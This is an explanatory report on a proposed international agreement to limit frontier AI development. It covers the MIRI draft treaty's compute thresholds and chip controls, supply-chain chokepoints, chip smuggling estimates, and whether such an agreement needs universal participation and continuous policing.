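# Enforcing an international AI development agreement: universal participation and continuous policing

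## What would an AI development agreement limit, and does one exist?

An AI development agreement is a pact in which states promise to limit how capable artificial intelligence becomes, or how fast it advances. It covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and does not restrict most other software. As of early December 2026 no such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted some. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wrote a very detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with notes on the precedents for them.

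The MIRI team worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think that building it with present methods could well kill everyone. Experts disagree widely about this, and the team relies on the many who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk that no regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. They add that a government might want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI in weapons.

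A common objection to an international AI development agreement is that it would fail unless every country joined and inspectors monitored compliance continuously. The strength of this objection depends on what the agreement limits.

### How developers build an AI system, and why proposals target chips

A frontier model starts out as an enormous set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer processes vast amounts of text and other data with the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The resulting numbers, called model weights, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Developers also train finished models further to improve or change their abilities, which they call post-training.

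All of this takes compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros). A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement forbids or supervises a training run.

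The danger comes from software, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues for regulating chips because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the hardware passes through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. The MIRI team concedes that China is building its own supply chain. Inspectors can also count chips, watch them and cut their power, which they can't do with files. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them, and no treaty could recall those weights.

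Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do rather than the amount of computation (compute) used to train them. But no one can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before training it, so an agreement has to use compute as a proxy. The proxy is imperfect because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### A halt, a cap or a slowdown

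Proposals for limiting AI differ in how much development they allow. A halt stops the advance of frontier AI, usually until some safety condition is met. A cap forbids training runs above a stated size and allows smaller ones, either freely or with a regulator's approval. Under a coordinated slowdown, developers keep advancing but agree on a pace, or on tests that each new model must pass before they go further.

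Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers on safety standards, and more international cooperation. He said he did not want to halt development.

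A halt needs the widest coverage. If it lasts for decades, as the MIRI team thinks it may have to, any developer outside it who keeps working will eventually pass the point where everyone else stopped. A cap set below what developers already do needs the same coverage, while a cap far above current practice would bind only the few who could afford to reach it. A slowdown can start with the few leading developers and work for as long as the rest stay behind them, but it has to include any who catch up.

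The forerunner of the MIRI draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a simple cap with two thresholds. States would forbid AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers of systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show safeguards such as outside audits and information security. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, expecting to have to lower it. Miotti left most of the policing for later. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency. As worded, the ban also covers possessing and using systems above the threshold, which would include models that people already rely on. The MIRI draft kept the 10²⁴ figure, though it counts 16-bit operations and Miotti counted 32-bit ones. It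 also let existing models stay in use and specified the inspections he had deferred.

### The MIRI draft, article by article

The text dates from November 2025, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished it under the same title in July 2026, in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It is formally a cap, but its limit is so low and its restrictions on research are so strict that it amounts to a halt.

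Under Article I, each party (a state that has accepted the agreement) agrees not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. It must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against such work in states that have not joined. Only parties may own or operate the kind of chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

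Article II of the draft defines superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the article also presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the agreed limits is an attempt at superintelligence, and an accuser need not prove intent. It defines a "training run" as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning, so that a developer cannot avoid the limits by splitting one big run into a small one and many later improvements. The numerical limits are as follows.

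| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training below those bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Running a cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared facility open to inspectors |

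Article III creates two bodies. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules. Its Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years, can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either government can veto anything the technical body does. This arrangement allows fast decisions, but every other country would live under rules that two governments control. The drafters acknowledge that other powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economies, and they leave further seats on the Council open to negotiation.

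Under Article IV's training limits, a developer who wants to train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first hand over the code, give the technical body supervised access to the data, and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the top threshold.

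Article V requires each party to find every cluster above the 16-chip threshold within 120 days of the agreement's start. By the same deadline, the party must move each cluster into a declared facility or declare its current location, and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. It must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners keep their hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

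The number 16 in the hardware rule comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, using the 8-bit number format and running at half capacity, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster just under 16 chips would need just over a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which assumes that owners do not link several small clusters together.

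Article VI requires monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication until they are in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval, but transfers of chip-making machines between parties need the Council's consent, because a state could join, build up an industry and then leave. Sales or transfers of either to non-parties have a presumption of refusal. The Council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to keep any state from stockpiling enough for a breakout, meaning a rapid move past the agreed limit, whether secret or open.

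Under Article VII, inspectors check what the chips in declared facilities are doing, using cameras, power measurements, reruns of declared work and people on site. Chips whose use they cannot verify must be switched off. The aim is to allow inference on existing models while preventing large-scale training. Allowing inference rests on the team's judgement in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence merely by running. This premise is likely to become outdated sooner than any other in the draft. If models can do a substantial part of AI research themselves, inference needs policing too, and the team says such controls would be more invasive and that their difficulty is unclear.

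Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because better methods could still increase AI capability if the agreement limited only compute. The restricted subjects MIRI lists include more efficient ways of training general-purpose systems, training spread over many separate sites, and better AI chips. Some of this work would need review by the technical body, and some would be illegal. Each party would set up or empower a domestic agency to enforce the rules. The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary.

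The remaining articles mostly set out procedures. Parties share information, protect whistleblowers and may demand inspections at short notice (Article X). A state that faces an inquiry has five days to respond (XI). Article XII permits "protective actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, military force. The technical body tests new models to see whether the thresholds still make sense (XIII), and the parties review the whole agreement every three years (XIV). A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others may make sure that it does not leave with the means to build superintelligence (XV).

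### Participation and coverage

Verification means finding out whether states keep the rules, which is the purpose of most of Articles V to X. Enforcement is what states do to prevent, stop or punish a breach. Even good verification does not provide enforcement, because a government may break the limits openly, leaving inspectors nothing to discover.

The other distinction is between universal participation, in which every state is a party, and universal coverage, in which the limits take effect everywhere, whether or not every state has consented. People who say that an AI agreement "needs everyone" often do not say which they mean. When Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", the structure of their draft shows that they mean coverage. The draft agreement begins with two parties, denies chips to outsiders and allows action against them. It relies on the contested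 theory that a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in or hold back the rest.

Taiwan shows that a government can comply with a treaty without being a party to it. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but its government has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. The MIRI team suggests the same for AI. An AI agreement could hardly work without Taiwan's compliance, because the chipmaker TSMC is based there, but Taiwan would not have to sign it.

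### Where matters stand in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on developing it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Both governments then dismissed Amodei's call in September. Trump called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax" and said the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. But Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, and a state-backed newspaper, the *Global Times*, attacked his plan as a way of holding China back. Beijing's reply is therefore weaker evidence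 of how it would treat a slowdown that bound both sides equally. Still, Mint noted that senior figures in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown.

Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the White House name does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence in the sense of the MIRI draft. Neither side explained which incidents should be reported through the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,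 2026).

The US and China made little further progress in November. In a speech on the 10th, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and would go on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened its controls on chip technology only days before (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

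Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contained this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. The agreement would limit how armies use AI, not how capable AI becomes. In Shenzhen that same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Some American politicians want AI development restricted. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

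MIRI has sketched how Washington and Beijing might work up to the agreement it proposes. They would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, periodically disclose information about their hardware, and give advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits that each side could verify. Of these steps, the two governments have agreed only to the channel. The text on AI they published in September provides for talks and alerts, but not for disclosing hardware or giving notice of training runs.

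The most recent step is domestic. On 3 December White House officials met six American companies that had signed an AI safety accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones concerns the size of a training run, and no Chinese company took part.

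## Does every country have to join?

The claim that an AI agreement fails unless every country joins rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A superintelligence that its builders could not control would harm people in every country.
2. An agreement restrains only the developers it reaches, so everyone's safety comes to depend on the least careful developer it misses.
3. Any country that stays out could build such a system, or host someone who does.
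4. The other countries could not prevent this without that country's consent.

The first two premises support universal coverage, but the case for universal participation also requires the third and fourth, which are both doubtful. Most countries own few AI chips, and governments can often stop a project abroad without the host country's consent, for instance by refusing to sell what the project needs. The first premise is also disputed. Someone who expects developers to keep control of very capable systems has much less reason to fear a single outsider.

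Supporters of a halt state the need for coverage in absolute terms. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once", and that avoiding extinction would take "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". The word "relevant" could exempt countries that have nothing to restrain. Some critics of their proposal make the stronger claim that an agreement is useless without everyone's consent. In a post on the web forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team attributes this objection to unnamed "some people", who argue that countries outside the agreement could still develop superintelligence, so cautious governments would refuse to give up their lead. The team accepts the danger ("If anyone builds it, everyone is at risk") but concludes that "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker."

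### Weakest links, best efforts and sums

A global public good benefits people in every country, including countries that did nothing to supply it. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by whose effort determines the supply. Some need only a single best effort, as when one country deflects an asteroid and protects everyone. Others depend on the sum of what all countries do, as the climate depends on total emissions. For weakest-link goods, the country that does the least sets the level for all. The standard example is a low island where each landowner builds a stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the others are.

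Restraint over superintelligence resembles the dyke because one successful project anywhere would be enough to cause the harm. But every landowner in the illustration has a stretch of shore, whereas a country with hardly any chips is more like a landowner in the middle of the island, whose dyke would protect nobody. A review of *Why Cooperate?* makes a similar point about climate change, which the world can limit without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little. The weakest-link model therefore fits AI only among countries that could build the forbidden system or help someone else to build it. That group is small if the system needs a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars, but large if a few thousand chips are enough.

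Partial participation would have different effects under other assumptions about the danger. If the main harms are unemployment or everyday misuse, they grow with the total amount of AI in use, so a coalition that covers most development prevents most of the harm. If the first developer to reach superintelligence could make it safe and then protect everyone else, safety would depend on the single best effort, and a halt that bound only the most careful developers would make things worse.

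Enforcement is also partly a single-best-effort problem. A government that controls the only source of an essential machine can deny it to every outsider, whatever the other governments do. Much of the case for a coalition depends on how many essential machines have only one source.

### An illustration with ten outsiders

Suppose ten countries stay outside the agreement and each has a 2% chance per year of building the forbidden system, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance that at least one country succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over ten years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

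If only two of the ten can obtain the chips, the yearly risk falls to about 4% and the ten-year risk to 33%. The table adds two variations and a column for a halt that lasts decades.

| Chance per country per year | Risk in one year | Over ten years | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outsiders at 2% | 18% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Two at 2%, eight at 0.1% | 5% | 38% | 77% |
| Two at 2%, eight at zero | 4% | 33% | 70% |
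| Two at 0.5%, eight at zero | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Successfully keeping chips from eight countries reduces the risk as much as if they signed the agreement. The other two still pose a one-in-three risk over ten years, which is far too high for anyone who, like the MIRI team, considers a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The parties need to either get those two countries' consent or make them much less likely to succeed.

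The arithmetic depends on the assumption that the outsiders' chances of success are independent. If all ten were waiting for the same event, such as the leak of one crucial method, they would succeed together or not at all. Ten outsiders would then pose the same risk as one, which is 2% a year and 18% over ten years. The yearly chance would also rise as methods improved and fall as an outsider's chips wore out.

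### What outsiders can do short of building superintelligence

A country that stays out can damage the agreement even if it has no frontier project of its own, because a company or a signatory government could move restricted research there, where inspectors have no access. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries as much about lost trust as about the research itself, since each country outside the agreement is one more place where a rival might be cheating.

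Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so even a few of them could do a lot for a country that had none. Their draft would forbid parties, and people and organisations under their authority, to fund, host, teach or equip restricted research anywhere in the world. They also propose paying former AI developers to work on safer subjects, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire. They want researchers to know that they risk arrest if they emigrate to evade the rules. But a party could arrest them only if they travelled or their new host country cooperated.

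Renting compute is a way around limits on both training and chip sales. A developer in a party state could rent chips in a country outside the agreement, and a developer outside could rent chips in a party's data centre without importing any. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, notes that American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China, subject to restrictions on the final use and checks against sanctions lists. An export ban alone would leave this route open. The MIRI draft would close it on the parties' side by having inspectors check what declared data centres are doing, whoever the customer is.

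Non-participation also has slower, commercial effects. Firms outside the agreement have no compliance costs, so they can undercut firms inside it, which gives those inside a reason to lobby their governments to leave. Firms outside would lobby against joining, because they could earn large profits by approaching superintelligence, while the rest of the world would share the damage if they went too far. An outsider might offer a more capable model than any available in member countries, which would make inference more dangerous.

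Finally, the parties would have to pay to monitor the countries that stay out. The cost would be highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few parties to share the work. Small countries might hesitate to join because the expense is large relative to their economies and their intelligence services are smaller. The MIRI team expects the United States and China to pay for much of the early monitoring.

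Monitoring costs and unfair competition would mostly weaken governments' willingness to stay in the agreement. Offshore labs and rented compute threaten the agreement more directly. They also qualify the comparison with Monaco, because a country with no AI industry of its own could host someone else's, though it would still need chips or access to them.

### What a coalition could offer and withhold

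The MIRI team replies that countries holding most of the chips and the means of making them could restrain the rest. They would first try to get outsiders to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and poorer members would also get technical help and have part of their costs paid. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment, and might be unable to sell AI services to members.

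In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a similar bargain for a milder agreement. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency would certify their rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. He would build up this agreement in stages, starting with a unique identity for each chip and a registry, then adding records of who has held each chip, with random audits, and later security features on the chips themselves. Belfield suggests that members could withhold chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

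Access to chips gives countries a stronger reason to join under Belfield's scheme than under MIRI's. Members of Belfield's could keep training frontier models under supervision, which would appeal to countries that want to train them. Under MIRI's halt, members would get chips only for running existing models and for small, approved training runs. That would appeal to a government that wants AI services, but not to one that wants to build the world's most capable system, which is the kind of government the coalition most needs to persuade.

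Threatening a country's trade to make it cooperate also has limits. According to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), linking trade to a global public good creates at best a coordination game, in which a country does well to join only if it expects enough others to join. An agreement that began with the two largest economies would therefore have an advantage.

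Whether a government would rather race also depends on what it thinks it would win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example with two rivals, assuming that winning the race has a value of at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%. Defecting then makes sense only for a government that thinks it has at least a 74% chance of winning. This figure follows if cooperation has a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe have a value of zero. A defector with a chance *p* of winning then expects 0.9 × 1.5 × *p*, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 0.74.

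The result of this calculation depends heavily on its inputs. If the chance of catastrophe is one in three, even certain victory is worth no more than cooperation. If a government thinks winning would be worth three times as much as cooperating, a 37% chance of victory is enough to tempt it. The odds of winning also depend on what other countries do. A small country is unlikely to beat the United States and China while both are racing, but its chances improve if both have stopped and do not notice what it is doing.

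In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a government that really understood the threat would want to sign, since building superintelligence would be suicide. They say people who imagine a defector are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They also point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because North Korea could build its weapons without using them, whereas they think building a superintelligence is itself fatal.

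Universal consent would require nearly every government to share a belief that experts dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares do not count on that. They say some countries might press ahead anyway, and the signatories would need monitoring and, as a last resort, force.

### The chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The coalition's power to withhold chips depends on how few firms can make them. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

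The table shows the main steps and the nearest Chinese substitute for each, since China has gone furthest towards replacing them. The Chinese entries come from a September 2026 study by Epoch AI.

| Step | Who controls it | Nearest Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei, whose best chip in 2026 does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 |
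| Making the processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), with mirrors from Zeiss (Germany) | Probably none before 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, about two generations behind |

These steps don't all give the same leverage. Nvidia is the easiest to get around, because other companies also design AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes just over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. The total computing power of Google chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. TSMC and ASML matter more, because nearly every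 leading AI chip depends on both, whoever designed it. ASML's most advanced machines cannot work without Zeiss's mirrors.

A coalition would therefore need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to join, or at least comply. If any of them kept selling to outsiders, the others' export bans would be much less effective. Germany has similar leverage through Zeiss, although a Dutch ban on exporting the finished machines would have most of the same effect. The United States is indispensable because the chip designers, Micron and most frontier developers are based there.

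China is also indispensable, because it has the developers closest to the American ones and the only serious attempt at a separate supply chain. The coalition could do without its factories. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching the frontier, and the team says it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

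### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the European Union's share at about 5% but gives no source.

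An older estimate, from Epoch AI in May 2025, gave China a larger share. It put China at 15% of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips and the United States at about three-quarters. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

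The ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The US government can regulate these companies, so it has some influence over the chips they keep in countries that might never sign the agreement.

Although these percentages favour the coalition, a country with a tiny share of the world's chips could still break the agreement. Stanford's report puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a country with a thousandth of that would have about 17,000. Working together at the efficiency the MIRI team assumes, they would reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours. They could match the compute used to train GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in about two weeks.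 But the largest training run that Belfield thought possible by 2030, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would take them around 370 years.

A small outsider could easily exceed the treaty's limit and still be far smaller than the largest projects. The limit is deliberately far below the level at which the MIRI team expects danger with today's methods. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so we can't tell whether such an outsider belongs with the two dangerous countries in the illustration or the eight harmless ones.

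Delay also makes the coalition's task harder. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so every year without an agreement leaves more chips in countries that may not join. If those countries could not get new chips after an agreement, their stock would shrink as chips broke down or became obsolete.

### How well would the coalition keep chips from outsiders?

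The best evidence comes from the American controls on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that they had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. It listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. It also estimated how much dealers on China's grey market were selling. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of it is detected, with a median of 25%, drawing partly on research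 on tax evasion.

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the largest single case, American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China.

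This much smuggling is not decisive in a race between two superpowers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that it is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that China would need to close the gap. But far less smuggling could break a halt. An outsider with just 1% of Epoch's estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under two days, under the same idealised assumptions as before.

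On the other hand, a coalition would be better placed to stop smuggling than American customs officers are now. China is a very large and rich buyer, and its law does not forbid reselling the chips. If China were a party, it would have to close that market, and a smaller outsider would have trouble creating one of its own. The MIRI draft also requires each new chip to be tracked from the factory onwards, which the present controls do not. The American experience is therefore good evidence that chips get past export bans alone, but weaker evidence of how many would get past a system with tracking.

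### Could China do without the coalition's chips?

If China stayed out, it could replace only a small part of what it lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, Huawei's total would equal 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Memory is the main constraint. About a third of Huawei's chips this year rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

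The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of 4%, since a hundredfold increase from there would be about four times what Nvidia makes now. Epoch's figure is the better guide because it counts the chips by type and by source of memory, and its total matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The Council also found that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Supplier countries would have to forgo such sales for years, at a high cost to their own companies.

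Denying chips to China would keep it behind the United States but wouldn't amount to a halt. One year of Huawei's chip production is more than fifty times the stock of the small outsider considered above. In defending their plan to track down existing chips, Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Both China and the United States would therefore have to agree. If they did, and brought their close allies with them, the MIRI team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

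### The risk that remains

Better methods are a harder problem for the coalition than smuggling, because they reduce the number of chips an outsider needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that methods improve about threefold a year. In an example from Stanford's report, careful work let OLMo 3.1 Think 32B perform comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Belfield says that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across many sites, would make his proposals "much less motivating".

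The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that research progress outside the coalition could, in an extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to do so. This is plausible if the country has to make the discoveries itself, but it would need less time if researchers moved there or someone in a member country leaked a method.

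The team also concedes that without global coverage, "a pause cannot fully eliminate the risk of an ASI-triggered catastrophe" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It claims only that a partial coalition would slow dangerous projects outside it and make the parties more likely to detect them. A government that shares the team's fears could reasonably accept this, because without an agreement the race continues and it faces the larger risk. But it would still want the coalition to grow. The team aims for membership at least as wide as that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined that treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

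## Why would the policing have to be continuous?

Policing would have to continue even if the parties to an AI agreement shut down their largest training clusters and deleted their most capable models on an agreed date. Hidden copies of those models might survive, factories would go on making chips, and a forbidden system would take fewer chips to build each year. Governments can finish some other kinds of disarmament in a day. Once inspectors have watched a crew cut up a missile, a government that wants it back has to build another.

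Policing would therefore have to last as long as the agreement, with no gap long enough for someone to finish a forbidden project unnoticed. Inspections can be fairly far apart while such projects are large. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. An inspector who visited every large data centre once a month would have several chances to notice a project of that size. A project that needed a thousand chips would be much easier to miss.

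### How better methods shrink a forbidden project

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wants governments to prepare early, asks which developments could take away their ability to restrain AI. He cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a fall of between two-thirds and more than 98%. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use is the slowest rate in that range.

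Suppose a forbidden system needs 100,000 chips today. If methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, the same system needs 100,000 ÷ *rⁿ* chips after *n* years. If *r* is 3, that is about 1,235 chips after four years. If *r* is 60, it is about 28 chips after two years. The table adds two other rates. Its last column gives the time until the system needs only 16 chips, the largest cluster that people can keep undeclared under the MIRI draft.

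| Yearly improvement in methods | Chips needed after two years | After four years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44,444 | 19,753 | 22 years |
| 3 times | 11,111 | 1,235 | 8 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 10 | Just under 4 years |
| 60 times | 28 | Less than one | Just over 2 years |

The calculation holds the length of the training run and the quality of the chips fixed. Newer chips do more work each, so the count would fall somewhat faster in practice. The calculation also assumes that the savings are the same at every size, which is doubtful. A method that saves a great deal on 100,000 chips may save little on thirty, and thirty chips may not have enough memory to train the model at all. It also assumes that the rate holds every year. At sixtyfold, the requirement drops below a single chip before the end of the third year, so it would be unwise to extend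 that rate very far. Finally, all the estimates describe a period in which companies could experiment freely. A halt would take away much of the compute that researchers use for experiments, and progress would probably slow.

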